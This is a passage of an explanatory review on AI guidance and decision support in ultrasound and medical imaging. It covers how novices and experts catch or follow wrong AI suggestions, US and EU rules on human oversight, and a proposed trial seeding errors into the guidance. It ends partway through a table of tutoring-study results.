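Lenning and colleagues point out that two earlier trials used the same equipment as the heart study and had favorable results, so the device does not explain the heart study's poor results. But participants in the earlier trials practiced for between an hour and two weeks, and Lenning and colleagues recommend at least an hour of introduction. The type of display may affect speed. Lenning and colleagues also describe a trial with 60 US Army medics in which software that only labeled organs did not slow the medics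 down. The software improved their images for two parts of the exam, but not for the right upper abdomen.

So practice seems to matter more than having guidance, but none of these studies varied only the amount of practice. A nurse who first uses a guided probe in an emergency is more like the Kalamazoo novices than the Stanford residents.

### When the novice's scan misleads the AI

Software that performs well on good images can still fail beginners, because the images they capture may be poor. Edström, Makouei and colleagues (*Human-AI collaboration for ultrasound diagnosis of thyroid nodules*, 2025) measured how much the answer depends on who is scanning. Thyroid nodules are lumps in a gland in the neck. Most are harmless, and doctors use ultrasound to decide which need a biopsy. Twenty operators in Copenhagen scanned the same five patients, one of whom had cancer. Eight were medical students,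 three were junior doctors and nine were senior trainees who used ultrasound every week.

Each operator scanned the nodule and rated its risk on a standard scale. They then froze the frame they thought best represented the nodule and marked the area to analyze. Samsung's S-Detect software labeled the nodule "possibly benign" or "possibly malignant", and the operator rated it again. The researchers used the rating and the nodule's size to work out whether each operator was in effect recommending a biopsy, and compared this with the consensus of three experts.

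S-Detect was right 71.3% of the time on average, ranging from 40% to 100% depending on the operator. The operators' recommendations did not improve after they saw the AI's answer, with 69.8% correct before and 69.2% after. Four of the five nodules were benign, so labeling every nodule benign would have been right 80% of the time, more often than S-Detect was. For the patient with cancer, S-Detect gave the right answer to only 15% of operators.

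The range from 40% to 100% doesn't show that the operators differed in skill. S-Detect was right 74.4% of the time for students and 72.2% for the senior trainees, and the lowest individual score came from a senior trainee. With five patients, one answer moves an operator's score by 20 points. Even if all 20 operators had been equally good at choosing frames and only the difficulty of the patients mattered, we would expect one or two of them to score 100% and about one to score 40%.

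The results for single patients are stronger evidence. For one benign nodule, S-Detect was right for 55% of the operators, which is close to chance, although the patient and the software were the same. Edström and colleagues attribute this to the choice of frame, because the software analyzes one flat slice of the nodule and the next slice may look different. Li and Wang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, add that the pressure on the probe, the focus and the marked area can also change the model's input. Agreement may be better on individual features than on the diagnosis. *Computer‐Aided Diagnosis in the Evaluation of Thyroid Nodules*, a study of such software's consistency between users, reports moderate to strong agreement on most features of a nodule but weak agreement on its shape.

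In most of the earlier studies in which S-Detect made junior doctors more accurate, very experienced operators had taken the scans and picked the best image, and the juniors only interpreted it. Those results may not apply to a beginner who works alone and has to take the scans and choose the image as well as interpret it.

An error that starts with the frame is also hard to notice. The AI's answer may fit the frame, so a student who compares the two finds nothing wrong. She would have to recognize that the frame is a poor sample of the nodule, which she failed to do when she chose it. She could easily freeze a second frame to see whether the answer changes. This would expose some unstable answers, but it is not an independent check. On the patient with cancer, 17 of 20 operators got the same wrong answer from their own scans, so two matching answers would have falsely reassured the student.

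In 11 of the 90 analyzable cases, operators changed their biopsy recommendation after seeing the AI's answer. Seven changes were from right to wrong and four were from wrong to right. Students made seven of the changes and senior trainees made only one, although there were more senior trainees. That fits the idea that novices are easier to sway, but the counts are tiny.

Some of the harmful changes may not have been due to wrong answers from the AI. Four of the 11 involved a large benign nodule that the experts would still have biopsied because of its size. S-Detect, which was built to judge whether a nodule is benign, correctly labeled this one benign for 90% of operators. An operator who lowered the risk rating because of that label could have ended up with the wrong recommendation.

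### Colored nerves and confident users

Anesthetists can numb an arm or leg by injecting an anesthetic next to a nerve, using ultrasound to steer the needle past arteries and other structures. Nerves are hard to see in a grainy gray image, so the company Intelligent Ultrasound sells ScanNav, software that colors the nerves, vessels and other landmarks on a live scan. An anesthetist who trusts misplaced coloring could put the needle in the wrong place.

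Bowness, Burckett-St Laurent and colleagues (2022), in *Assistive artificial intelligence for ultrasound image interpretation in regional anaesthesia*, measured how often the software's coloring was wrong in 720 videos of healthy volunteers. Three experts judged each video. Of the 1,624 structures on which a majority agreed, the software colored the wrong place for 48 (3.0%) and missed 57 (3.5%). (The paper's abstract swaps these two figures.) One injection near the groin accounted for 33 of the 48 misplaced patches, and the software colored the wrong place for 21.9% of the structures for that injection.

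However, specialists recorded the videos, and based on the thyroid experiment we should expect more errors on a beginner's scans. Intelligent Ultrasound paid for the study, and some of the authors worked for or advised the company.

The experts' verdicts are also less reliable than they appear from the percentages. Bowness, Morse and colleagues (2023), in *Variability between human experts and artificial intelligence in identification of anatomical structures*, asked 19 experts to outline structures on 30 of the scans. They scored each pair of outlines as twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas, so identical outlines score 1 and outlines that don't overlap score 0. Two experts' outlines scored 0.88 on average for arteries but only 0.48 for nerves. The software's outlines of nerves scored 0.41 against the experts'. For the radial nerve in the arm, at least half of the comparisons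 between two experts showed no overlap at all. Novices cannot be expected to catch an error there if specialists would not agree that the outline is wrong.

The coloring seems to help non-specialists. In *Evaluation of the impact of assistive artificial intelligence on ultrasound scanning for regional anaesthesia* (Bowness, Macfarlane and colleagues, 2022), 21 anesthetists without advanced training in these injections scanned volunteers after two hours of teaching. They found the correct view in 90.3% of scans with the coloring and 75.1% without, and correctly identified 88.8% of structures with it and 77.4% without. The assessors could see whether the software was on, which may have inflated the differences.

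Even with the coloring, the anesthetists misidentified 24 of 212 structures. They may have followed misplaced color or misread the image despite correct color. The assessors recorded the anesthetists' mistakes but not the software's, so the trial data cannot show which errors had which cause. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, no one has yet tested sonographers with deliberately wrong suggestions during live scanning.

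Users' confidence rose little, if at all. The 21 anesthetists rated theirs at a median of 8 out of 10 with the coloring and 7 without, not a significant difference. In an earlier study, *Exploring the utility of assistive artificial intelligence for ultrasound scanning*, 15 non-experts and 15 experts scanned with and without ScanNav. According to a review by Marino, Hagh and colleagues (2024), *Artificial intelligence‐assisted ultrasound‐guided regional anaesthesia*, the non-experts' median confidence was 7 with the software and 6 without, again just short of significance. Together, the two results make a small real increase plausible. The non-experts also gave the software positive feedback more often than the experts did.

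Confidence can also rise without an improvement in performance. In *Learning curve analysis of artificial intelligence-assisted ultrasound for teaching popliteal fossa sciatic*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained 21 residents in Shanghai to find a nerve behind the knee, ten of them with a similar coloring tool. The two groups' success rates did not differ significantly at any stage, and both groups succeeded in 98% of the last five scans. Yet all ten residents who used the AI rated their confidence in using the skill with patients 5 out of 5, while the others averaged 4.5. An extra lecture on the technology may have contributed to the AI group's confidence, which was not unreasonable given their 98% success rate. But they had never had to find the nerve without the color, so neither they nor their teachers knew whether they could.

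In the Stanford trial, performance improved, but trust in AI was about the same in both groups. Twenty of the 38 residents answered a survey at the end. Half of them said they would generally trust AI functions on ultrasound devices, and 70% would trust guidance for positioning the probe. The same percentage would trust automatic interpretation of the images, which the trial's software did not provide. The percentages are rough because so few residents answered, but they suggest that the residents' trust depended little on their experience with the tool.

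Catching errors depends on whether people become less confident when the guidance is wrong, and average confidence over all scans cannot show that. Bowness and colleagues collected data that could at least show whether confidence tracked success. Their anesthetists rated their confidence after each scan, before the assessor recorded whether the view was correct. The view was wrong in 6 scans with the coloring and 15 without. If the anesthetists were as confident in those scans as in the rest, they did not recognize that anything was wrong.

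## What regulators ask of the person using the guidance

The US rule for guided-scanning software requires evidence that users get good images, but not that they can recognize a bad instruction. The European Union's AI Act comes closer to requiring evidence that they can recognize one, but the relevant articles do not apply yet. Makers of medical devices tend to run the studies that regulators require, which may be one reason why trials of guided scanning count good images but not the errors users notice.

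### Two failures in the US rule

Under US law, a new type of medical device starts in the highest risk class. In 2019 Caption Health asked the FDA to place Caption Guidance in the middle class, and the agency agreed in February 2020, subject to conditions. The FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Acquisition and/or Optimization Guidance System* (2025), published in June, made those conditions a general rule. Other companies can now get similar software cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent and meets the same conditions. The risks the FDA saw in Caption Guidance therefore affect what competitors have to test.

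The rule lists two risks. One is that a fault in the algorithm, software or hardware causes the device to fail to provide guidance for getting a diagnostic-quality image. The other is "Operator failure to follow the guidance provided by the device", through human error. In both cases the FDA expects the harm to be delay, a longer examination or unnecessary extra procedures.

The table has no entry for an operator who follows wrong guidance. A wrong arrow could count as a device failure, since it doesn't guide the operator to a good image. The FDA's 2020 decision summary, in the copy by Innolitics, mentions low-quality images due to algorithm errors. But the only mistake the table lists for the nurse is failing to follow the software's instructions. It doesn't cover a nurse who prevents harm by rightly ignoring a wrong arrow.

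The rule's testing conditions have the same gap. Makers must measure the quality of the images that representative users obtain and show in a usability test that the training program works, but they don't have to measure whether users recognize errors. However, they must discuss "use-related risk analysis/human factors data", which seems broad enough for the FDA to request a test in which the guidance is wrong without changing the rule.

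### A usability test that was hard to fail

Before the first authorization, Caption Health ran a usability test at Northwestern Memorial Hospital with five groups of users: hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, registered nurses, medical residents, and medical assistants. The nurses, who were also in the main trial, had five to six hours of teaching and practice over two days. The others had an hour and a half. Everyone then scanned a stand-in for a patient on their own and tried to record all ten views, with the manual and training materials at hand.

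A user passed by auto-capturing at least one view. All users passed, auto-capturing 76% of the views on average. The groups did not differ significantly, which is encouraging given that the medical assistants had an hour and a half of training.

But capturing one view in ten is a very lenient requirement. If the views were independent, someone with a 20% chance of capturing each would pass about 89% of the time. Because the test counted auto-captures, the software also determined who passed. A false approval would have counted as a success, and noticing the error would not have improved the user's result.

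The test showed that people from different professions could operate the software after brief training. The FDA concluded that the test revealed no use errors that could harm the patient or the person scanning. However, a nurse who follows a wrong arrow is using the software as its maker intended, so a search for use errors might well miss this case.

Two months later the FDA cleared an updated version with more instructions for moving the probe and changes to the quality meter and auto-capture. According to the clearance summary, also available from Innolitics, the company supported these changes with software tests and another usability test, with 16 people who had never scanned before and nine who had. The usability test covered two critical tasks that the changes affected, and again found no use errors likely to injure a patient.

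The original authorization also includes a plan that lets the company improve the algorithm later with only limited clinical testing. Updates may well make the guidance better, but they can also change its weak points, so that what users know about them is out of date. A nurse who has learned to distrust the software on one view could be wary of the wrong view after an update.

### Who answers for a bad image

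The label for Caption Guidance states that "Product users are responsible for image quality and diagnosis." It also requires a qualified medical professional to check that the images show the right anatomy in enough detail for the measurement. Unlike a sonographer, a nurse who uses the software because she cannot judge an ultrasound image cannot meet this responsibility on her own.

Professional advice can have the same problem. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* recommends that users confirm that each view shows the right anatomy in the right plane, and that they discard any inadequate auto-captured clip. This advice is for sonographers, who are trained to make these checks. The review ranks scanning guidance as the least risky of four uses of AI in ultrasound, below automated measurement, diagnostic suggestions and report drafting.

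The FDA has a reasonable case for not asking more of the nurse. Sonographers are scarce, and it authorized the software partly so that patients could have heart scans in places where nobody could offer them before. An expert interprets the images afterwards, so a bad clip will probably just lead to another scan. In the main trial, the only reported adverse event was skin pain from a warm probe, which was unrelated to the guidance. If the nurse catches an error, she saves the patient a second visit, but on this view the patient's safety doesn't depend on her doing so.

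This works as long as someone who can read ultrasound looks at every scan and the error is visible in the image. The error isn't always visible, since some enlarged hearts in the main trial looked normal on the nurses' scans even though the scans were readable.

### When software also reads the scan

The first condition is weakening too. During the authorization, the company ran its own AutoEF software on the trial's scans. AutoEF estimates the ejection fraction, the share of blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat, but gives no estimate without good enough clips of two views. It gave an estimate for 65.5% of the nurses' exams and 85.1% of the sonographers'. When it gave estimates for both exams, they differed by about four percentage points on average.

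These figures partly support the FDA's view, because poorer scans more often led to no answer than to a wrong one. The cardiologists judged that 70.4% of the nurses' exams had usable clips of both views, so AutoEF was slightly stricter overall. But AutoEF and the cardiologists may have accepted scans from partly different patients. The summary doesn't report how often AutoEF gave an estimate from clips the cardiologists had rejected, and an average difference of four points can include a few large errors.

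In the student study described earlier, experts saw only about 15% of the scans, and software alone cleared the rest. The FDA's rule requires a warning that only "qualified medical professionals" may interpret images taken with guidance. This seems to rule out the same arrangement in ordinary care unless a professional also signs off on the scans the software clears.

The warning offers less protection when a doctor holds the probe. In bedside ultrasound, the treating clinician often takes the images, interprets them and decides what to do, according to the editorial *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted POCUS* (Kapoor, Wallach and colleagues, 2026). Most current machines, including handheld ones, have AI that automates measurements such as the ejection fraction. The editorial suggests that AI can also help novices assess fluid in the lungs and look for blood clots in the veins, and that a bedside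 exam with AI support can reduce the need for full ultrasound studies.

A doctor without ultrasound training is a qualified medical professional but also a novice in the sense used here. The FDA's rule doesn't specify that the interpreter must be qualified in ultrasound. If the guidance leads such a doctor to a misleading view and the software reads it as normal, she may never order the full study that would reveal the mistake. The patient would then go home with an undetected disease, which is a more serious harm than the delays and repeat exams in the FDA's table.

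### What the European Union asks

The EU's AI Act treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if an outside body has to assess the device. It divides responsibility for human oversight of high-risk systems between the provider, which makes the system, and the deployer, which uses it and may be a hospital.

*Article 14*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. The provider must enable them to understand the system's abilities and limits, detect anomalies and unexpected performance, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

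The requirement about anomalies addresses the nurse's problem more directly than anything in the US rule. But the provider has to enable these things only "as appropriate and proportionate", and Article 14 sets no minimum share of anomalies that users must catch and no test. A company might argue that a paragraph in the manual and a stop button are enough.

The duty on automation bias is especially hard to define. In *Automation bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out that a requirement about awareness is difficult to enforce, and argue that the Act's focus on providers does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias. If a hospital gives a nurse only four minutes per patient, she may not have time to apply what the manual taught her. Explaining the bias also has limits, since it did not reduce omission errors in Skitka's follow-up experiment.

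Article 14 requires a second opinion only when a system identifies people remotely, for example from their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control. The article does not require a second person to confirm what a heart scan shows.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a deployer, such as a hospital, to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and to support them. The deployer must also monitor the system and suspend its use if it has reason to think the system poses a risk.

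Article 26 does not define the competence an overseer must have. If it means the ability to judge the scan, the nurse cannot be the overseer. The hospital could appoint the cardiologist, but she sees the images hours or days later, and Article 14 requires oversight while the system is in use. If competence means only training on the device, the nurse qualifies but may still be unable to notice when an arrow is wrong. Hospitals must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. If the software records when a nurse replaces an auto-captured clip, these logs could give a first estimate of how often nurses reject clips the software approved.

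Neither article has taken effect. They were due to apply to the first high-risk systems in August 2026, but in July *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists separately, such as remote identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, including medical devices. Products on the market by then are exempt until their makers significantly change the design, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

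The same regulation weakened a duty that applies to all AI systems. Companies and hospitals previously had to ensure that their staff had enough AI literacy. Now they must "support the development" of it, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

Under a new clause, AI used only for "non-safety related aspects of user assistance" no longer counts as a safety component, a status that can make a system high-risk. The maker of an ultrasound machine with built-in guidance might claim that its arrows are just assistance. The exemption does not cover AI whose failure would endanger health, so whether it applies may depend on how much harm a wrong arrow can do. The FDA's short list of harms would support the maker's claim.

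By August 2027 the European Commission must specify where other product laws already give protection equal to the AI Act's. In those areas it can limit Article 14 of the Act, but not Article 26. The EU is also revising its medical-device law. The German inspection association TÜV-Verband warned in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) that this reform could take medical devices out of the AI Act. According to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, the committee kept most of the Commission's proposal.

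Technical standards could still define "effectively overseen" in a way that a laboratory can test. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. The others are in development, so their drafters could still ask for a test with seeded errors.

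### The missing experiment

*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports that, as of October 2026, no experiment had exposed sonographers to deliberately wrong AI suggestions during live scanning. The evidence on automation bias in imaging comes from mammograms, chest X-rays and pathology slides. The review's single author did not aim for an exhaustive search and could have missed a small study. But the search covered ultrasound in general, so it would probably also have found a large experiment with nurses.

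Results from still images may not carry over to scanning with a probe. A person with a probe can move it and look again, which should make errors easier to catch, but she also has to control her hand, watch the screen and keep to a schedule, which could make this harder. The review calls for experiments on this question and for training that exposes people to wrong advice in a simulator.

A trial could have participants scan healthy volunteers, since a wrong instruction would waste only a few minutes. Some sessions could use phantoms, artificial body parts that produce ultrasound images, so that every participant scans the same anatomy and sensors can record exactly where the probe was. But phantom images are often cleaner than real ones, so volunteers would be the better test of whether participants notice subtle errors.

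Researchers would add code that occasionally changes what the screen shows. It might reverse an arrow for ten seconds, approve a view that is slightly off, or give no signal when the picture is good. The errors should resemble mistakes the software has made, because absurd ones would be too easy to spot. Participants would know that the guidance can fail, but not when. They could press a button whenever they doubted it, and after each view they would say whether an expert could use the clip. Their responses would give a catch rate and a false-alarm rate.

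The trial would need guided nurses, unguided nurses and guided sonographers. The unguided nurses would see only the starting position and the example picture. At set moments, the researchers would place the probe on the same bad views that the software approves for the guided groups, and ask the unguided nurses whether the picture is good enough. If unguided nurses reject these views and guided nurses accept them, the software's approval is leading nurses to accept views they could otherwise recognize as bad. If both groups accept them, the nurses lack the knowledge to see the problem, and a warning to be careful won't help much. The sonographers' answers would show how many of the errors an expert can see.

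Suppose the researchers want to tell a catch rate of 20% in one group from 40% in another. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the number of seeded errors per group is

*n* = [1.96 √(2 × 0.3 × 0.7) + 0.84 √(0.2 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.6)]² / (0.4 − 0.2)² ≈ 82,

where 0.3 is the average of the two rates.

This assumes that responses to the 82 errors are independent, as if each error were shown to a different person. But some people are more watchful than others, so showing ten errors to one nurse reveals less than showing one error to each of ten nurses. To correct for this, we multiply *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of errors per person and *ρ* measures how similar one person's responses are. The value of *ρ* for guided scanning is unknown. If we guess 0.2, the requirements are as follows.

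| Seeded errors per person | People per group | Seeded errors per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82 | 82 |
| 5 | 30 | 150 |
| 10 | 23 | 230 |
| 20 | 20 | 400 |

Ten errors per person looks practical. If one view in ten contains an error, each participant records 100 views, a third as many as each nurse recorded in the main Caption Guidance trial. Eight nurses, the number in both large heart-scan trials, would be too few however many errors each encountered, because with *ρ* at 0.2 they could never provide more information than 40 independent errors. Waiting for 230 errors to occur naturally would take about 11,000 patients at HeartFocus's rate of false approvals.

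A much smaller test could still be useful. With almost no extra effort, the company could have added one false approval to its second usability test, which had 16 inexperienced users. The result would have been crude, but if none of the users had noticed the false approval, a true catch rate above about 17% would have been unlikely.

The full trial would also need to compare false alarms before crediting one group with better judgement. A group that catches 20% of errors and rejects 10% of good guidance has a *d′*, a measure of how well it tells bad guidance from good, of about 0.44. A group that catches 40% of errors and rejects 25% of good guidance has a *d′* of about 0.42. The second group catches twice as many errors only because it rejects guidance more readily.

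## Wrong suggestions given to people of different experience

Nobody has run that trial with people performing ultrasound scans, but researchers have run simpler versions with still images and, more recently, with teaching. They show people a suggestion for each case, make some of the suggestions wrong, and count how often people follow the wrong ones. The image studies mostly compare junior doctors with specialists, so even their beginners know more about the task than the nurse knows about ultrasound.

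### Twelve wrong ratings out of forty

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale on which higher categories mean a stronger suspicion of cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested category from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong. The group sizes and average experience in the table come from Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*.

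| Readers | Average experience with mammograms | Rated correctly, suggestion right | Rated correctly, suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | nearly 11 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was right, ten years of experience made almost no difference. A hospital that looked only at those cases might conclude that five months of practice is enough.

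The table also shows how well each group told correct suggestions from wrong ones, because a reader who gave the wrong category after a correct suggestion must have rejected it. Inexperienced readers rejected about 20% of the correct suggestions, and when the suggestion was wrong, they chose the right category about 20% of the time. That gives a *d′* of roughly zero, compared with 0.2 for the moderately experienced and 0.8 for the very experienced. The true values are probably somewhat higher, because a reader could reject a wrong suggestion and then choose another wrong category.

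Three in ten of the last 40 suggestions were wrong, so someone who copied them all would have scored 70%. If the percentages in the table hold for those 40, the inexperienced readers scored about 62%, the moderately experienced 64% and the very experienced 71%, so only the very experienced did as well as someone who copied every suggestion. This scoring is harsh, since neighboring BI-RADS categories can lead to the same treatment.

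The experiment can't quite measure how far bad advice misleads people, though it is often cited for that, because it had no unaided condition. Dratsch and colleagues acknowledge this, according to Diagnostic Imaging. Sánchez writes that accuracy "fell" from 79.7% to 19.8% among the inexperienced, but the two figures come from different mammograms. If these readers would have rated 25% of the 12 problem images correctly on their own, the wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about five percentage points. If they would have rated 60% correctly, the drop was about 40 points. Without an unaided condition, it is also unclear whether the specialists did better because they resisted the suggestions or just because they knew more about those 12 images.

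The use of a simulated AI is a smaller problem than the high error rate. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, wrong advice harmed physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. The high error rate may make readers warier than they would be at work, because they meet a mistake every few minutes. But that doesn't seem to have happened to the inexperienced readers, who gave the AI's accuracy a median of nine out of ten and their own ratings two out of ten. These readers overestimated their aid and had nothing as easy to read as the gauges that Skitka's students failed to look at, even though those students underestimated theirs.

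A larger companion experiment had a similar result. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) had 92 radiologists rate both breasts on 15 mammograms, and 8 of the 30 AI suggestions were wrong. Radiologists saw a suggestion only when they clicked a button. They tended to follow right and wrong suggestions alike, and adding explanations or an introductory video about the weaknesses of AI made little difference.

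### The same readers with and without help

A brain-scan study includes the comparison that the mammogram experiment lacked. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, bulges in an artery that can burst. Each radiologist read the same 20 scans twice, at least four weeks apart, once with commercial detection software and once without. On ten of the scans, the software had marked something harmless, most often a loop in a blood vessel. These were real mistakes from clinical use.

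The table shows how often readers rated the places with false marks as certainly free of an aneurysm.

| Readers (three in each group) | Without the software | With the software |
|---|---|---|
| Residents with a year or less of neuroradiology | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Board-certified radiologists | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Board-certified neuroradiologists | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

Without the software, the residents were as sure as the neuroradiologists, so these places were not obviously harder for them. With the software, only the residents changed their ratings significantly. They also recommended a follow-up MRI for 21 of the 30 false findings, up from 9.

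One explanation, which Kim and colleagues did not test, is that the two groups originally gave the same answer for different reasons. A resident may report no aneurysm because they didn't notice a vessel loop, while a neuroradiologist reports none because they noticed the loop and recognized it. When the software marks the loop, the resident can't say what else it could be. If so, part of a specialist's experience is knowing harmless explanations for things that look alarming.

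With only three people per group, one unusually trusting resident could account for a good part of the change. The researchers also showed everyone five correct examples first and told them to look at the software's marks before the original images. The residents had good reason to like the software, since they found 69% of the aneurysms on their own and all of them with its help.

Radiologists may act on a false mark even when they recognize it. Two of the radiologists said they would feel obliged to follow up a marked spot for legal reasons even if they doubted that it was an aneurysm.

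Other studies that tested people before and after they saw the AI's answer found similar results. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of X-ray reading, found that correct AI feedback raised accuracy by 13.0 percentage points for students and 13.4 for all participants. Wrong feedback lowered it by 9.6 points for students and 4.8 for all participants. Since the overall figure includes the students, the qualified participants must have lost less than 4.8 points on average.

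AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a Milan study, led by the radiologist Filippo Pesapane, in which experience made less difference. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, and the researchers shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category. In half of the altered cases, the radiologists recorded their own rating before they saw the AI's. The least experienced pair then replaced a correct rating with the AI's wrong one in 38.3% of cases, and the most experienced pair did so in 28.3%. The difficulty of the images cannot explain these errors, because the radiologists had already rated the images correctly.

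When the wrong suggestion came first, the least experienced pair followed it in 25 of 60 cases and the most experienced pair in 18. With only two people per group, the difference could reflect personality rather than experience. An error of one category is small enough for a specialist to accept as a reasonable difference of opinion. This may be why ten years of practice helped less here than with the aneurysms.

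Junior doctors may also become more certain without looking again. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* reports the reasons radiology residents gave for revising their assessments after seeing an AI's output. When they changed the BI-RADS category, they cited an overlooked finding and greater trust in the AI about equally often. When they changed only their confidence, they mainly cited trust in the AI.

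### Cancers the software missed

The Munich study covered false marks, but not aneurysms that the software had failed to mark. Specialists seem much more vulnerable to missed findings than to false marks. In the eye-tracking study described earlier, breast-screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience found far fewer cancers when they used an AI that had missed them (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026, *Automation bias in action*).

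The same readers did better on normal mammograms that the AI had wrongly marked. They correctly dismissed 21% of these on their own and 39% with the AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* quotes the researchers' conclusion that developers should focus on avoiding missed cancers, since readers may dismiss false marks.

The figures don't necessarily show that the readers recognized the false marks as false. With the AI, they called back about 39% instead of 71% of the women with missed cancers, and 61% instead of 79% of those with false marks. Some of this could be a general shift toward calling mammograms normal. Low suspicion scores on the marks may also have reassured the readers. On one normal mammogram that AuntMinnie describes, the software gave its marks scores of only 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers had marked something suspicious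 there on their own, and two did so with the AI.

Still, the contrast with the neuroradiologists makes sense. A false mark directs the specialist to one place, where she can use what she knows. When the software misses a cancer, she has to search the whole image as carefully as if the software weren't there, and knowing what cancer looks like does not keep her searching. The readers' eyes settled on fewer points per second in the cancers that the AI missed, though the drop was small, from 0.47 to 0.44. Several of the Munich radiologists assumed that the developers had tuned their software to miss very little, and worried little about aneurysms it might have missed.

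When the AI fails to mark a cancer, a novice's detection rate may fall less than an expert's, because the novice would have found fewer of the cancers unaided. No study here tested this. If so, an AI's omissions would do the most harm among its most skilled users, and its false marks among the least skilled.

### Who gains from good advice

People with less experience also have more to gain from an AI that is usually right. In the chest X-ray experiment *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, 117 doctors in internal or emergency medicine and 106 radiologists judged a handful of cases online. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*, the non-radiologists became significantly more accurate with annotated advice, while the radiologists improved only slightly. Most radiologists had little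 room to improve because they already got most of the cases right.

Skin-cancer studies show the same pattern. According to *How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway?*, a review of earlier reviews, AI raised the share of cancers that generalists found from 64.6% to 92.5%, and the share that expert dermatologists found from 84.2% to 86.3%. The generalists' specificity fell by 6.3 percentage points, so part of their gain came from suspecting cancer more often. If two lesions in a hundred were cancerous, they would raise about 11 extra false alarms for each extra cancer they found. That may be a good exchange for a disease like melanoma, but suspecting cancer more often isn't the same as learning to tell lesions apart. The studies also used selected images instead of ordinary patients.

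It is harder for people to improve on an accurate AI. *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis* describes a 2020 experiment by Tschandl and colleagues in which clinicians with AI support did better than either the clinicians alone or the AI alone. In *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology*, a 2025 study, 41 clinicians improved from 69% to 80% with a model called PanDerm, and the least competent improved most. PanDerm alone scored 81%. The clinicians must have corrected some of its mistakes, but they evidently overruled it wrongly about as often.

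Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, finds it puzzling that the eye-tracking study appeared in July 2026, a week before a study in which AI raised general radiologists' cancer detection rate toward that of breast specialists. Pesapane thinks the person using the AI explains how both results can be true. But the same readers could easily produce both, and the explanation may simply be that the eye-tracking result comes from cancers the AI missed, whereas the detection rate covers all cancers, most of which the AI finds.

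Specialists tend to make the opposite mistake of ignoring good advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarizes earlier research in which experts tended to rely on AI too little and novices too much. In that research, experienced radiologists were also more likely to ignore correct advice, especially if it contradicted their first diagnosis.

Hospital data suggest that specialists discount AI outside the laboratory too. In a Stockholm screening trial with about 55,000 women, AI software read mammograms alongside two radiologists. DOTmed reports that the radiologists called back 4.6% of women whom only the AI had flagged, compared with 14.2% of those whom only a radiologist had flagged. Most flags in screening are false, so a low callback rate is not necessarily a mistake. But AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* describes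 a concern from the trial's initial results that radiologists too often agreed with the AI when it was wrong and disagreed when it was right.

*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) compares non-experts on an art task with professionals on a dermatology task. In cases where the advice was misleading, both groups were right about 51% of the time before seeing it. After seeing it, the non-experts were right 34% of the time and the professionals 44%. The professionals were more likely to keep a correct answer when the advice was wrong (85%, compared with 67% for non-experts), but less likely to switch from a wrong answer to correct advice (10%, compared with 31%).

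The tasks were different, so experience may not explain the gap. But within the art task, the people who did best under misleading advice tended to do worse when the AI was right. Much of the apparent good judgment in such a test may be unwillingness to change one's mind.

### Tutors who disagreed more

A tutoring study allows a closer look at this possibility because it gave trained and untrained people the same task. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 members of Prolific, a website for paid research participants, to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. Effective praise credits the student's effort on something specific, so "good job" doesn't qualify. Everyone first completed a short training module.

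Each person judged 20 replies without AI and 20 with each of four versions of AI help. In every version, GPT-4 labeled each reply as effective or not effective, and in three versions it also added written reasons, highlighting or both. The researchers arranged for 16 of the 20 labels in each version to be right and 4 to be wrong. The figures below for judgments made with AI are averages over the four versions.

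| | Tutors, no AI | Tutors, AI | Untrained, no AI | Untrained, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers overall | 69.6% | 71.6% | 71.4% | 75.5% |
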